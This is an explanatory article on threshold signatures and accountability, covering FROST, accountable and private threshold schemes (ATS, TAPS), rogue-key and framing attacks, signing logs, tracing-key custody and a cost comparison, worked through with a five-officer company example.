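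The number of possible quorums limits this approach. Choosing 15 of 30 signers gives about 155 million quorums, which Poelstra (2015) considered prohibitive in *Efficient Accountable Multisignatures*. Choosing 50 of 100 gives about 10²⁹, and Boneh, Drijvers and Neven describe building a tree that large as infeasible.

Poelstra suggested a way to avoid listing the sets, which works like Shamir's secret sharing in reverse. For the five officers, the company would publish only three points. Each point is a sum of all five public keys, with each key multiplied by its officer's position number raised to the power 0 for the first point, 1 for the second and 2 for the third. A quorum then picks a polynomial that equals zero at the position of everyone who isn't signing. If Dev and Eli are absent from positions 4 and 5, the polynomial is (z − 4)(z − 5) = 20 − 9z + z². The gate multiplies the three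 published points by 20, −9 and 1 and adds them. Dev's and Eli's keys cancel out, leaving 12 times Ana's key plus 6 times Ben's plus 2 times Chloe's. A polynomial of degree 2 can't be zero at more than two positions, so at least three officers have to take part. In Poelstra's draft, the sections meant to argue for correctness and security contain only headings.

### Rogue keys

Adding public keys creates a danger that doesn't exist when the gate checks each signature separately. Let C and D be the public keys of Chloe and Dev. Eli waits until he has seen them, picks a number z, and registers a public key E that cancels them out:

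E = zG − C − D

C + D + E = zG

Eli knows z, so he can sign on behalf of all three. He picks a random k, computes R = kG and e = H(R, m, L), where L is the list "Chloe, Dev, Eli", and publishes s = k + ez. The gate adds the three public keys, gets zG, and accepts the signature. Chloe and Dev appear to have approved a payment they never saw. Putting the list in the hash doesn't help, because Eli can compute the hash himself. The same key lets him forge a simple BLS multisignature by publishing zH(m).

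Micali and colleagues trace the failure of several earlier multisignatures to this attack. One vulnerable scheme, which Ohta had co-designed, had formal security theorems. The theorems were correct, but their definition of security didn't cover attackers who interfere with key generation.

The most direct remedy is to require anyone who registers a public key to prove they know the matching secret key. Eli can't do this, because the secret key for E is z minus Chloe's and Dev's secret keys, and he doesn't know either of those. Boldyreva's security proof assumes that registration includes such a proof. Boneh, Drijvers and Neven argue that this requirement is hard to enforce and fits badly with cryptocurrencies, where anyone can create a key without registering it. They also note that it may suit a fairly stable group whose members can check one another's keys once. It seems easy to enforce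 in a company with five officers.

Micali and colleagues wanted proofs of knowledge without trusting a registration authority to check them. The officers exchange public keys, each proves knowledge of the matching secret key, and each checks everyone else's proof. Every officer then puts the keys into a Merkle tree and publishes their own key with the hashes that lead from it to the root. Before accepting a signature, the gate checks that the keys of everyone on the list lead to the same root. If the list includes even one honest officer, that officer must have checked all the other keys. If everyone on the list is dishonest, no honest officer is being framed.

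Another way to prevent the cancellation is for the gate to multiply each public key, before adding them, by a number that comes from hashing the complete set of keys. To cancel C and D, Eli would have to know their multipliers before choosing E, but the multipliers change unpredictably whenever E does. This method requires no proof from anyone. Boneh, Drijvers and Neven adapted it for BLS multisignatures from earlier Schnorr multisignatures.

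These remedies are easy to apply incompletely. In the first scheme of Ağırtaş and Yayla, the members set up the group with a form of secret sharing in which dealers publish a polynomial's coefficients, each multiplied by G, much as FROST's dealer does. In November 2026, nearly five years after first posting the paper, they reported that an attacker who controlled all but one member could forge a signature for any subgroup of two or more by choosing the published coefficients dishonestly. In a group of at least three, the attack worked even if every member had proved possession of their secret key, because nobody had to prove knowledge of the coefficients. The revised scheme requires a proof for every coefficient. It also requires the members' keys to be distinct, includes an identifier for the group in the message hash, and makes the verifier check the values published during setup.

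### What corrupt officers cannot do

An ATS has to protect innocent officers even when there are enough corrupt colleagues to approve a payment without them. In Boneh and Komlo's security game, the attacker can have any number of secret keys, including t or more, and can get honest officers to sign other messages. The attacker wins by producing a valid signature on a message that traces to an officer whose key the attacker doesn't have and who never signed that message. The attacker also wins by producing a valid signature that doesn't trace to anyone.

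This game covers both forgery and framing. Suppose the attacker has only Ana's and Ben's keys, and no other officer has signed the payment. Any valid signature must trace to at least three people, so a forgery would trace to someone innocent, and a secure scheme makes producing one infeasible. If the attacker has the keys of Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, they can easily produce a valid signature, but not one that traces to Eli. Boneh, Partap and Waters likewise require that n − 1 corrupt signers cannot frame the remaining one, even if they choose their own public keys dishonestly.

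The rule about untraceable signatures also prevents corrupt officers from hiding who signed. In the threshold variant that Poelstra described in 2019, they could omit the commitment to their individual signatures and still make the payment. With an ATS, the gate accepts only signatures that can be traced to at least three officers.

Four conspirators can still choose which three of them sign. If Dev organizes the fraud and leaves the signing to Ana, Ben and Chloe, the signature will correctly show that those three signed, but it won't show Dev's involvement.

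Dev can also appear in the record without having done anything wrong, because the guarantee doesn't cover stolen keys. If a thief copies Dev's key and signs with it alongside Ana and Ben, the signature lists all three, as it would if Dev had approved the payment. Dev would need other evidence to show that he hadn't.

Even so, the company learns which key to replace and whose laptop to examine. Micali and colleagues had a similar use in mind for a certificate authority that runs on several servers. If the authority issues a false certificate, its operators can see from the signature which servers to suspect.

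## What signing transcripts and logs can prove about who signed

A company may want to know who approved a payment but still use FROST, perhaps because its bank accepts only ordinary Schnorr signatures or because it doesn't want competitors to see which officers approve what. It could keep a separate record of the signers. The coordinator handles every partial signature before adding them up, so it can log them.

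### Checking one partial signature

A FROST coordinator stores a public share for each officer, which is the point Pᵢ = xᵢG, where xᵢ is that officer's key share. The officer's partial signature is sᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢbᵢ + λᵢxᵢe. Multiplying both sides by G replaces each secret with a point that the coordinator already has:

sᵢG = Dᵢ + ρᵢBᵢ + eλᵢPᵢ

Holder i sent the points Dᵢ and Bᵢ in the first round, and anyone with the list of signers and the message can compute ρᵢ, λᵢ and e. The equation is the ordinary Schnorr check applied to one holder, with eλᵢ in place of e.

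In the earlier three-holder example, holders 1 and 3 had the shares 10 and 5, so their public shares are 10G and 5G. Their combined nonces were 8 and 5, their Lagrange coefficients were 7 and 5, and e was 4. For holder 1, the right-hand side is 8G + 4·7·10G = 288G, which wraps round to 2G. For holder 3, it is 5G + 4·5·5G = 105G, which wraps round to 6G. These results match the partial signatures they sent, 2 and 6, so both partial signatures pass.

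Suppose holder 3 sends 9 instead of 6. The total is then 11, which wraps round to 0, and the signature (2G, 0) fails because s should be 8. The coordinator can then check the two contributions separately. Holder 1's passes, but holder 3's fails because 9G is not 6G. *RFC 9591*, the FROST specification by Connolly and colleagues, recommends checking the combined signature first and the individual contributions only if it fails. The combined signature always passes when every contribution is valid, so the coordinator can then skip the individual checks.

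Identifiable abort is the ability to find the culprit after a failed signing attempt. Some threshold schemes need much more machinery to provide it. According to *LaTSEC* (Arzaki, Esgin and colleagues, 2026), signers in many lattice-based schemes, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, must hide their partial signatures behind random masks to protect their shares. Nobody can then check a partial signature directly, so some schemes make signers attach long proofs, and another runs an extra protocol after a failure. LaTSEC restores the direct check by giving each signer a single share made of small numbers and a matching public "abort key".

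### Why identifiable abort does not identify the approvers

Arzaki and colleagues define identifiable abort by three acceptable ways for a signing session to end: the honest signers all stop and blame the same people, the coordinator stops and blames someone, or the session produces a valid signature. Anyone blamed must actually be corrupt. The definition doesn't require a successful session to identify anyone.

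A fraudulent payment comes from a successful signing session. Ana, Ben and Chloe want the money to move, so they follow the protocol correctly and the coordinator has no reason to flag them.

Identifiable abort can direct suspicion at an officer who behaved well. RFC 9591 counts refusing to take part as misbehavior, along with sending malformed partial signatures. FROST can't identify who refused, so the specification leaves that to the application and suggests excluding the misbehaving participant from future signing as one reasonable response. Exclusion makes sense for servers that should sign every valid request, but in the company, Dev may be refusing because the supplier looks fake.

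The check can also accuse someone who did take part honestly, as CertiK's *Threshold Cryptography II* (2025) explains. CertiK, a blockchain security company, considered FROST software that has no coordinator, so the signers send their points and partial signatures directly to one another. In its example, participant 1 is dishonest and participants 2, 3 and 4 are honest:

1. Participant 1 sends one pair of nonce points to participants 2 and 3, and a different pair to participant 4.
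2. Everyone computes the binding factors, R and e from the list they received. Participant 4 has a different list and therefore gets different values.
3. Participants 2 and 3 check participant 4's partial signature against their own values. It fails, so they blame participant 4.
4. Participant 1 knows the nonces behind both pairs and sends each person a partial signature that fits that person's list. Nobody blames participant 1.

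The group might then expel participant 4, depending on how the software handles failures. CertiK proposes an extra round in which the signers confirm that they all received the same points, which works if at least two of them are honest. Arzaki and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that all the signers receive the same messages before the next round begins.

A dishonest coordinator can cause similar trouble. The MuSig2 specification on bips.dev warns that whoever combines the nonces can always make signing fail and then claim that an honest signer sent something invalid. Such an accusation, like a claim that someone approved a payment, needs evidence that whoever makes it could not have made up.

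### A coordinator's database

The simplest record of successful sessions is a database in which the coordinator stores the quorum that produced each signature. After a fraud, an auditor can look up the signature and find the three names recorded for it.

Boneh and Komlo describe this as a badly designed tracing system. It assumes that every valid signature came from an honest coordinator. Even without corrupt signers, the system needs strong unforgeability, which means that nobody can produce a new signature even on a message the group has already signed. Otherwise, someone might turn a recorded signature into a different valid signature on the same payment, and the auditor would find no entry for it.

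Strong unforgeability doesn't help if the signers are corrupt. They can arrange with the coordinator to produce a signature without recording it, as Boneh and Komlo point out, or delete the entry afterwards. With FROST, they don't need the company's coordinator, because combining partial signatures requires no secret key. Ana can do it on her own laptop and send the result to the gate.

If the gate has a list of the payments it made and one of them isn't in the coordinator's database, the auditor knows that someone bypassed the usual procedure but still can't tell which of the ten possible trios signed.

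The database could also contain a false entry. An administrator could change "Ana, Ben, Chloe" to "Chloe, Dev, Eli", and no one could detect the change from the signature. The company's auditor might have good reasons to trust the administrator, but its insurer might not.

### Saved partial signatures

The coordinator could also save the list of signers, their nonce points and their partial signatures as evidence for each entry. Anyone with the public shares could then check each signer's contribution and confirm that the contributions combine into the signature the gate accepted. An administrator acting alone would find it much harder to change the names, because the false entry would need partial signatures that pass the check for Dev and Eli.

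A corrupt quorum can produce those. In the three-holder example, once holders 1 and 2 have worked out holder 3's share, they can run the protocol with one of them acting as holder 3. This produces the partial signatures 2 and 6 and the signature (2G, 8), as in the row for holders 1 and 3 in the earlier table. Both partial signatures pass the check, although holder 3 took no part.

Ana, Ben and Chloe can do the same with the $4 million payment. They compute Dev's and Eli's shares and run a session in the names of Chloe, Dev and Eli. The coordinator's file then contains a complete, valid transcript that falsely shows that Dev and Eli signed. A trusted dealer who created the shares and secretly kept them could do this alone.

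This possibility also gives guilty officers an excuse. If Dev did sign, he can say that three colleagues computed his share and used it, and nobody can prove him wrong from the transcript. Saved partial signatures are therefore convincing only to someone who believes that no three officers pooled their shares. An auditor may believe that when a bad payment resulted from an honest mistake, but will find it hard to assume when investigating a fraud that needed three signers.

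Partial signatures can be poor evidence even when every signer has a separate key. The MuSig2 specification says that they "are not signatures", because an attacker can forge one without knowing the secret key. AdamISZ's *Forgery with a fake key in MuSig2* works through the algebra. The attacker joins a session as two signers and uses Dev's public key for one of them. MuSig2 hashes only the totals of the signers' nonce points, so the attacker can choose the totals first and work out e before choosing the individual points.

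From there, the attack resembles the forgery that works against a single Schnorr signature when e is known in advance. The attacker picks Dev's partial signature at random and solves the checking equation backwards for nonce points that make it pass. The attacker then gives the other false signer the points needed to reach the chosen totals, but doesn't know the secret numbers behind them. The attacker therefore can't compute that signer's partial signature, and the session fails. The attack can't authorize a payment, but it can leave a record in which Dev appears to have tried to approve one.

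Jonas Nick, one of the specification's authors, said in a comment on AdamISZ's explanation that there was "some chance" of preventing the attack by hashing every individual nonce point. RFC 9591's version of FROST does this, so the MuSig2 attack doesn't carry over directly. However, *BIP445* (siv2r, 2026) proposes a variant of FROST for Bitcoin that follows MuSig2's design more closely, and its accompanying files include a document about forging partial signatures.

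The choice of variant also affects whether the list of signers from the first round is reliable. In *Two-Round Threshold Schnorr Signatures with FROST*, an earlier draft of the specification, Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2022) rejected a faster variant because it doesn't guarantee that the people who started a session are the ones who produced the signature.

### Personal signatures in an append-only log

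The officers can prevent others from fabricating their contributions by signing each contribution with a personal key that is unrelated to the shared key. Dev's device would use his personal key to sign the payment, the list of co-signers, his nonce points and his partial signature. The coordinator would reject any contribution that lacked a personal signature. Three colleagues can compute Dev's key share but not his personal key.

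RFC 9591 assumes that the coordinator can tell who sent each message. An authenticated connection may be enough for that, but it doesn't necessarily leave evidence the coordinator can show anyone else. But an insurer can check a signer's personal signature on a message without trusting the coordinator.

The coordinator can store these signatures in an append-only log. For example, each entry could include a hash of the one before it, and the company could send the latest hash to its insurer every hour. If an administrator deleted or changed an old entry, the hashes after it would no longer match the ones the insurer had received.

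*Pod* (2025), which describes how a group of servers can maintain a shared record, sets out what evidence of this kind should achieve. The servers sign their messages, and an identification function takes a collection of those messages and returns a list of culprits. Whenever the servers violate the protocol's safety guarantee, some collection of messages must allow the function to identify more than a specified number of culprits. The function must also never identify an honest server, whatever messages it receives. *Pod* calls this requirement "no-framing".

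Personal signatures protect the officers from framing, as long as nobody has stolen their keys. But an investigator may have no messages to examine. Ana, Ben and Chloe can run FROST on their own laptops, skip the personal signatures and never contact the log, because they only have to send the gate the finished signature.

No identification function can safely identify a signer from that signature alone, because any officer it named might not have signed. Boneh and Komlo include this limit in their formal definition of a private threshold signature, in which the tracing algorithm always fails.

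An append-only log protects the entries it receives, but it can't ensure that every signature is logged. It works well for auditing ordinary approvals, in which the officers use the company's software and have nothing to hide. But officers who conspire can agree to sign with other software that doesn't send entries to the log.

### A commitment hidden in the signature

Poelstra's 2019 proposal, which hides a commitment to personal signatures inside the group signature, uses a technique known as sign-to-contract. The officers first put their personal signatures on the payment into a file c. They compute a nonce point R₀ in the usual way, and then replace it with

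R = R₀ + H(R₀, c)G

They also add H(R₀, c) to s, so that the signature still passes the ordinary check. For instance, if the nonces add up to 7 and the hash is 6, R is 13G, which wraps round to 2G. With the same key and the same e as before, the signature is again (2G, 8), so an outsider can't tell that this one contains a commitment.

To prove who signed, someone reveals R₀ and c. Anyone can then recompute R and check the personal signatures in the file. Finding a different file that fits the same R is infeasible, so nobody can substitute other names later. The signers need to know how R was formed before they agree to use it, so they can also inspect the file first.

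This would help if Ana and Ben had deceived Chloe. Her software could withhold her partial signature until it received a file with personal signatures from all three. When the company discovered the fraud, Chloe could reveal the file to prove that Ana and Ben had approved the payment with her.

The proposal works only if at least one honest signer has kept the file and is willing to reveal it. Eli can't extract the file from the signature, and Poelstra left open whether an outsider could reconstruct such a commitment. The technique also needs a signature with a random component, which BLS signatures don't have.

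Poelstra also considered committing to the partial signatures, so that officers wouldn't have to make separate personal ones. Each partial signature depends on e, which depends on the commitment, so this seems circular at first, but audience members suggested ways around that. Personal signatures are still safer in FROST, because a corrupt quorum could compute partial signatures from other officers' shares and fill the file with them.

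If all three signers are corrupt, they can leave out the commitment. Poelstra suggested that trusted hardware could then provide some accountability. The company could keep each key share in a hardware security module, a device that uses a key without revealing it, and program the device to sign only when the commitment is present. The officers could then neither pool their shares nor sign without leaving a record. However, the insurer would have to trust the devices and the people who set them up, because a signature made with a secret copy of the shares would look no different from one made by the devices.

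### Whether an approval is valid without the record

The table shows what three corrupt officers can do to each record if they aren't using restricted hardware.

| Record | Can they make it identify innocent officers? | Can they get a valid approval without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator's database | Yes, with the administrator's help | Yes |
| Saved partial signatures | Yes, by computing other officers' shares | Yes |
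| Personal signatures in an append-only log | No, unless they have stolen keys | Yes |
| Hidden commitment to personal signatures | No, unless they have stolen keys | Yes |

The last column matters most to an investigator who suspects collusion. If a corrupt quorum can produce a valid approval without creating the record, the record may be missing for a fraudulent payment even if it exists for every legitimate one.

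The gate could pay only when it receives the record, but the quorum must not be able to fabricate that record. Suppose the gate requires the three partial signatures along with the finished FROST signature. Ana, Ben and Chloe can send partial signatures in the names of Chloe, Dev and Eli, and the gate will accept them. The gate must require something that only the officers on the list can produce, such as signatures made with their personal keys.

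Now suppose the gate releases the $4 million only if it receives a valid FROST signature and valid personal signatures on the payment from three officers. Ana, Ben and Chloe can no longer get the money without identifying themselves, unless they have stolen someone else's key. But the personal signatures alone are enough to establish that three officers approved the payment, and which three. Without the FROST signature, this is the trivial scheme of separate signatures.

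Together, the two requirements also meet the definition of an ATS, because every approval the gate accepts can be traced to at least three officers, and only to officers whose personal keys were used. The company has therefore built an identifiable multisignature and attached a FROST signature to it.

Other designs make individual contributions part of the approval from the start. In *QUASI* (2026), a group of 3f + 1 parties can tolerate up to f corrupt members, and at least 2f + 1 parties must contribute to an approval. Each party has an independently generated key. The contributions combine into one approval, which may include the list of contributors, but they aren't valid signatures by themselves. The approval doesn't have to look like a signature from one person.

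The FROST signature can still be useful to the company if another system needs it. Suppose the money is on a blockchain that accepts any valid signature under the company's public key. The company's gate could require personal signatures, but Ana, Ben and Chloe could bypass it by sending their FROST-signed payment directly to the blockchain. The personal signatures are a real condition of approval only if the system that finally moves the money requires them.

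Alternatively, the company could give the gate its own part of the signing key and require that part, as well as three officers' shares, for every payment. The gate would contribute its part only after storing the officers' personal signatures. The blockchain would show one ordinary signature, and the company would know who had approved each payment. But an investigator would have to trust whoever runs the gate, since anyone who copied the gate's part of the key could help three officers sign without a record. Boneh and Komlo avoid relying on the gate by putting an encrypted record of the signers in the signature itself.

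## Signatures whose signers only a designated tracer can identify

Boneh and Komlo call this design a threshold, accountable and private signature (TAPS). Anyone can check that enough officers approved the payment, but only a tracer, who holds a secret tracing key, can find out which ones. If the company published the tracing key, the scheme would become an ATS. If it destroyed the key, nobody could identify the signers, as with a private threshold signature.

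The web server whose owner splits its key among several machines could use such a scheme too. The owner would keep the tracing key offline. If an impostor site appeared with valid signatures, the owner could trace them to the machines the attacker had broken into.

### The five algorithms

A TAPS consists of five algorithms:

1. Key generation takes the number of officers and the value of t. It produces a public key, a secret key for each officer, a secret key for the coordinator and the tracing key.
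2. To sign, an officer uses a secret key to make a partial signature on the payment.
3. To combine, the coordinator uses its own key to turn t partial signatures into a finished signature.
4. To verify, the gate checks the finished signature against the public key.
5. To trace, the tracer applies the tracing key to a signature and gets either the names of at least t officers or a failure message.

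The coordinator needs no secret in FROST or an ATS. In a TAPS it holds a secret key, which protects only the signers' privacy, so someone who steals the key still can't forge an approval or frame anyone. The coordinator doesn't have to keep records, and the tracer can leave the tracing key in a safe deposit box until someone needs it.

### Encrypting an accountable signature

Boneh and Komlo give a general method for turning any ATS into a TAPS, using public-key encryption and zero-knowledge proofs. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt data with a public key, but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt it. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A Schnorr signature similarly shows that Ana knows the secret key behind P without revealing it.

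Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe approve the payment:

1. They make an ATS signature, which identifies them.
2. The coordinator encrypts it with the tracer's public key. The encryption also hides its length, which could otherwise give away the number of signers.
3. The coordinator makes a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted data is a valid ATS signature on this payment.
4. The coordinator signs the payment, the encrypted data and the proof with its own key.

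The finished signature consists of the encrypted data, the proof and the coordinator's signature. The ATS public key would reveal t, so the TAPS public key contains only a commitment to the ATS public key, a value that hides that key but can't be matched to a different one.

The proof has to establish three facts. First, the coordinator encrypted the data with the tracer's public key, so conspirators can't use a key that nobody holds. Second, the data is a valid ATS signature on this payment, so they can't insert random numbers or an old signature from Dev and Eli. Third, the ATS public key matches the commitment, so they can't invent five new officers and sign on their behalf.

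With FROST and a log, three corrupt officers could get a valid approval and leave the log empty. Here the gate rejects any signature without a valid proof, and nobody can feasibly make that proof without an ATS signature to encrypt. The officers therefore can't get the money without giving the tracer a record of who signed, even if the coordinator helps them.

The coordinator's signature in step 4 protects privacy. Without it, an attacker might slightly alter the encrypted part of a genuine signature, submit the result for tracing as a different signature, and learn who signed the original. The tracer prevents this by first checking that the coordinator signed exactly that data. This also means three officers can't produce an approval without the coordinator's key, so a coordinator who refuses to cooperate can hold up payments.

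### What an attacker can try

The accountability game is the same as for an ATS, except that the attacker also receives the coordinator's key and the tracing key. If the scheme is secure, four corrupt officers, the coordinator and the tracer together can't make a signature that traces to Eli.

For privacy, Boneh and Komlo use the two coin-flip games described earlier, in which the attacker tries to tell which of two quorums made a series of signatures. In both games, the attacker has neither the coordinator's key nor the tracing key, but can ask for any signature to be traced except those in the test.

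Signing must be random to keep the attacker from doing better than guessing in these games. If signing were deterministic, the attacker could request two signatures on the same message, naming the same first quorum each time but a different second one. Identical signatures would show that the first quorum had made both.

### A version built on Schnorr signatures

Proving facts about an encrypted ATS signature is a lot of work for the coordinator, so Boneh and Komlo also designed a more efficient scheme based on Schnorr signatures. It publishes R, which is a sum of random points and reveals nothing about who signed. It encrypts s because otherwise anyone with the officers' public keys could test all ten trios to find the one that signed.

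In the earlier multisignature example, Ana, Ben and Chloe had the secret keys 3, 9 and 4, and their signature was R = 7G and s = 5, with e = 4. Suppose the tracing key is y = 6, so the tracer's public key is T = 6G. The coordinator encrypts s with a method called ElGamal. It picks a random number u, say 3, and publishes two points:

U = uG = 3G

V = sG + uT = 5G + 18G = 23G, which wraps round to G

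The tracer recovers sG by computing V − yU = G − 18G = −17G, which wraps round to 5G. The tracer then computes R + eY for each trio, where Y is the sum of the trio's public keys. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, Y is 5G and the result is 27G, which also wraps round to 5G. None of the other nine trios gives this result.

The coordinator's proof assigns a mark of 1 to each officer who signed and 0 to the others. Without revealing the marks, it shows that the marked officers' keys pass the Schnorr check, that U and V encrypt the right s, that the marks add up to t, and that every mark is 0 or 1. Without the last condition, Ana could give herself a mark of 3 and everyone else 0. The marks would add up to 3, and she could sign alone using three times her secret key.

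Trying every possible quorum would take too long in a large group, so the coordinator can also encrypt the marks for the tracer. One version encrypts each mark separately. Another uses Bulletproofs, a compact proof system, and packs about 40 marks into each encrypted value. This makes signatures much shorter for large groups, but the tracer needs roughly a million curve operations to unpack each value.

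The finished signature doesn't pass an ordinary Schnorr check. A TAPS could help a company hide its approvers from competitors, but not if the company's bank accepts only standard signatures.

### Confirming a suspected quorum

Boneh and Komlo also suggest a weaker form of tracing called quorum confirmation. The investigator names a suspected quorum, and the tracer uses the tracing key to check whether that quorum made the signature. The signature no longer has to contain enough information to identify the quorum from scratch, so it doesn't have to grow with the number of officers.

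The company would lose nothing by this, because the tracer could test all ten trios. But a large group has too many possible quorums to test, so the investigator would need other evidence to narrow them down. The guess also has to match the whole quorum, so an investigator who suspects only Chloe can't ask whether she was one of the signers.

### Who should hold the tracing key

Since corrupt officers can't avoid leaving a record, their remaining option is to stop the tracer from reading it. A similar problem arises with group signatures, which Chaum and van Heyst introduced in 1991. *Foundations of Group Signatures* describes a group with many members, one public key and a single manager. Any member can sign for the group anonymously, and the manager can identify the signer. Boneh and Komlo describe a TAPS as a group signature that needs t signers. (The term "threshold group signature" usually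 means something else, namely that several authorities share the manager's job.)

Micali and colleagues objected that someone could "eliminate" group managers, and the same objection applies to a TAPS tracer. Backup copies of the tracing key would help, but each copy increases the risk of theft.

Gennaro, Goldfeder and Ithurburn, in *Fully Distributed Group Signatures*, raise the opposite concern, that a manager can unmask any member at will. A TAPS tracer can do this too, and others might not know, because decrypting a signature doesn't change it. The tracer could sell the names to a competitor or refuse to reveal them after a fraud.

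A tracer could also lie to an investigator, since the accountability game covers only the output of the tracing algorithm. In the general construction, the investigator can ask for the decrypted ATS signature and check it against the officers' public keys, so a tracer who wanted to blame Dev would need a signature made with Dev's key.

The Schnorr version provides weaker evidence because the tracer recovers only the point sG. Anyone can choose a trio, compute R + eY and claim that this was the decrypted point. The tracer therefore needs to prove that it decrypted correctly. Revealing y would prove this, but would also expose the signers of every other payment. The tracer can instead use a standard zero-knowledge proof to show that it used the right y without revealing it. Boneh and Komlo's tracing algorithm outputs only the names, so the company would have to add this proof.

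### Splitting the tracing key

Boneh and Komlo mention that several parties could share the tracing key. The company could split it among its auditor, a regulator and someone appointed by a court. The table compares three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who can secretly identify signers? | Who can prevent tracing? |
|---|---|---|
| One tracer | The tracer | The tracer |
| Any two of three holders | Two holders together | Two holders together |
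| All three holders | All three together | Any one holder |

Requiring any two of the three holders seems the best fit for the company. Its auditor might be reluctant to embarrass the management that hired it, but the regulator and the court appointee could trace the payment without the auditor. No holder could leak the names alone, and if one share were lost, the other two holders could still trace the payment.

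The holders can trace a signature without rebuilding the tracing key. Suppose they split y = 6 with the line 6 + 2z, so that the auditor's share is 8, the regulator's is 10 and the court appointee's is 12, which wraps round to 1. To trace the signature with U = 3G, the auditor computes 8U = 24G, which wraps round to 2G, and the regulator computes 10U = 30G, which wraps round to 8G. The Lagrange coefficients for positions 1 and 2 are 2 and −1, so the combined result is 2·2G − 8G = −4G = 7G. This equals yU, and subtracting it from V gives 5G as before.

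Each holder should prove that their contribution is correct. Suppose the regulator sees the auditor's 2G first and sends 6G instead of 8G. The combined result is then −2G, or 9G, and subtracting it from V gives 3G, the result for Ben, Chloe and Dev. The regulator has cleared Ana and framed Dev. To prevent this, the holders can publish their shares multiplied by G when they set up the key, and each can then give a zero-knowledge proof that their contribution uses the same share.

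The company also needs a rule for when the holders may trace a payment, because they can trace a legitimate payment as easily as a fraudulent one. *VeilFL* (2026) proposes a two-stage rule for a different setting, federated learning, in which many participants train a model together without pooling their data. One committee can recover a pseudonymous identifier for a participant. A second committee can link that identifier to an entry in a directory, but its honest members help only after the same participant has committed a set number of separate faults. The scheme's threat model excludes a committee with enough corrupt members to open an identity.

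Two corrupt holders of the company's tracing key could likewise ignore its rule. *Traceable Verifiable Secret Sharing and Applications* (2025) presents a version of ElGamal meant to hold those who share a decryption key accountable. A similar scheme might discourage the auditor and the regulator from misusing their shares.

The holders also need the signature itself, so they can't trace its signers if the gate's administrator deletes the only copy. The company can guard against this by sending each signature to its insurer as soon as the gate accepts it. This doesn't reveal the approvers to the insurer.

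### Notaries and witnesses

Two later schemes require other people to consent before the tracer can act. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability*, criticize TAPS for relying on one coordinator and one tracer and assuming both are honest. They also argue that tracing is sensitive enough to need approval from outside authorities. For example, the police and a finance department might both have to agree before anyone traces a company's transactions.

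In DeTAPS, the members of a consortium run a blockchain together, and its consensus process selects one of them to combine or trace each signature. An attacker can't predict which member to target. Each member does this work inside an enclave, a protected area of a processor that is supposed to keep data secret even from the computer's owner. The members therefore don't see the signers' names or t.

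When officers sign, they choose notaries from an approved list. The selected member's enclave encrypts the ATS signature so that tracing requires both the tracing key and a contribution from every chosen notary. A proof shows that the notaries are on the list, and a form of searchable encryption lets each notary find the signatures they are responsible for.

Li and colleagues tested a prototype with Intel's SGX2 enclaves and Ethereum software. The prototype took about 10 seconds to combine 100 signatures with five signers each, about 10 milliseconds to verify one signature, and just under 5 seconds to trace 100 signatures in the enclave. In a real investigation, waiting for the notaries to decide would probably take much longer.

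*Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) proposes HiTAPS, which has a single coordinator and tracer and doesn't need enclaves. The signers secretly choose witnesses, who play much the same role as the notaries in DeTAPS. The coordinator publishes a tag for each witness, computed from the payment, the witness's identity and a key shared by the coordinator and that witness. When someone requests a trace, the witnesses look for their own tags on a public bulletin board. Those who find one decide whether the signature is worth tracing and, if so, send the tracer an encrypted contribution.

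The paper says that the coordinator never learns who the witnesses are, but in its construction the coordinator decrypts the list of witnesses and prepares a tag for each.

On a laptop processor, HiTAPS took 217 milliseconds to combine a signature from five signers and 370 milliseconds to trace one with five witnesses. Verification took between 131 and 928 milliseconds, depending on the number of witnesses. An optimized version reduced the combining time to 137 milliseconds and verified signatures in about 41 milliseconds regardless of the number of witnesses.

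In both schemes, the signers choose who must consent to tracing, which is a serious drawback for investigating fraud. Ana, Ben and Chloe could block tracing by including one friendly notary or witness who would refuse consent. The formal accountability games don't cover this, because tracing always runs to completion in them. The company would do better to choose the auditor, the regulator and the court appointee in advance, so that the officers have no say in who can identify them.

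### Newer constructions

Signatures on a public ledger may stay there for decades, and a large quantum computer could break the ElGamal encryption that hides the signers. *Lattice based threshold accountable and private signature* (2024) presents the first TAPS designed to resist quantum computers.

Boneh and Komlo left a version based on BLS signatures for future work. In *多重宇宙下具有隐私和责任的阈值签名方案*, 田, 陈 and colleagues (2026) propose one for oracles, services that supply blockchains with outside data such as prices. Each signer encrypts a BLS signature for the tracer before sending it, so even the coordinator doesn't learn who signed. 田, 陈 and colleagues assume the tracer is honest.

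As published, the scheme requires each signer to prove that the encrypted signature is valid under some public key, but not that the key belongs to a group member. An outsider could create three new key pairs and submit three contributions that pass the check, and the tracer would find no matching names. The proof also doesn't stop one member from contributing three times. The proof in Boneh and Komlo's Schnorr version prevents both problems because it uses a fixed list of public keys and counts each key at most once.

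The published implementations of these schemes are research prototypes. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of an organization using a TAPS to approve real transactions.

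## What each design costs

A TAPS signature for the company's five officers is about twelve times as long as a FROST signature. The designs also differ in how much work they require from the gate, the officers and whoever manages the keys. The table compares them for the company's rule that at least three of the five officers must approve.

| Design | Signature size in bytes | Gate's work | Signing rounds | Setup | Replacing an officer | What outsiders learn |
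|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FROST | 64 | One Schnorr check | 2 | Trusted dealer or joint key generation | New shares, same public key | That the group approved |
| Threshold ECDSA | 64 | One ECDSA check | 2 or more | Trusted dealer or joint key generation | New shares, same public key | That the group approved |
| Three Schnorr signatures | 192, plus 1 for names | Three Schnorr checks | 1 | Each officer makes a key | Gate changes one key | Who signed |
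| ASM of Micali and colleagues | 64, plus 1 for names | Add three keys, one Schnorr check | 3 | Officers exchange keys and proofs | Officers build a new key tree | Who signed |
| BLS with a bitmap | 48, plus 1 for names | Add three keys, compare two pairings | 1 | Each officer makes a key and proves knowledge of it | Gate changes one key | Who signed |
| MuSig2 with a key tree | Up to 224 | One Schnorr check, up to four tree hashes | 2 | Officers combine keys for ten trios | New tree and root | Who signed, if they know the officers' keys |
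| TAPS, Schnorr version | 777 | A proof that grows with the group | 2 or more | Officers' keys, a coordinator's key and a tracing key | New public key | That enough officers approved |

### Where the bytes come from

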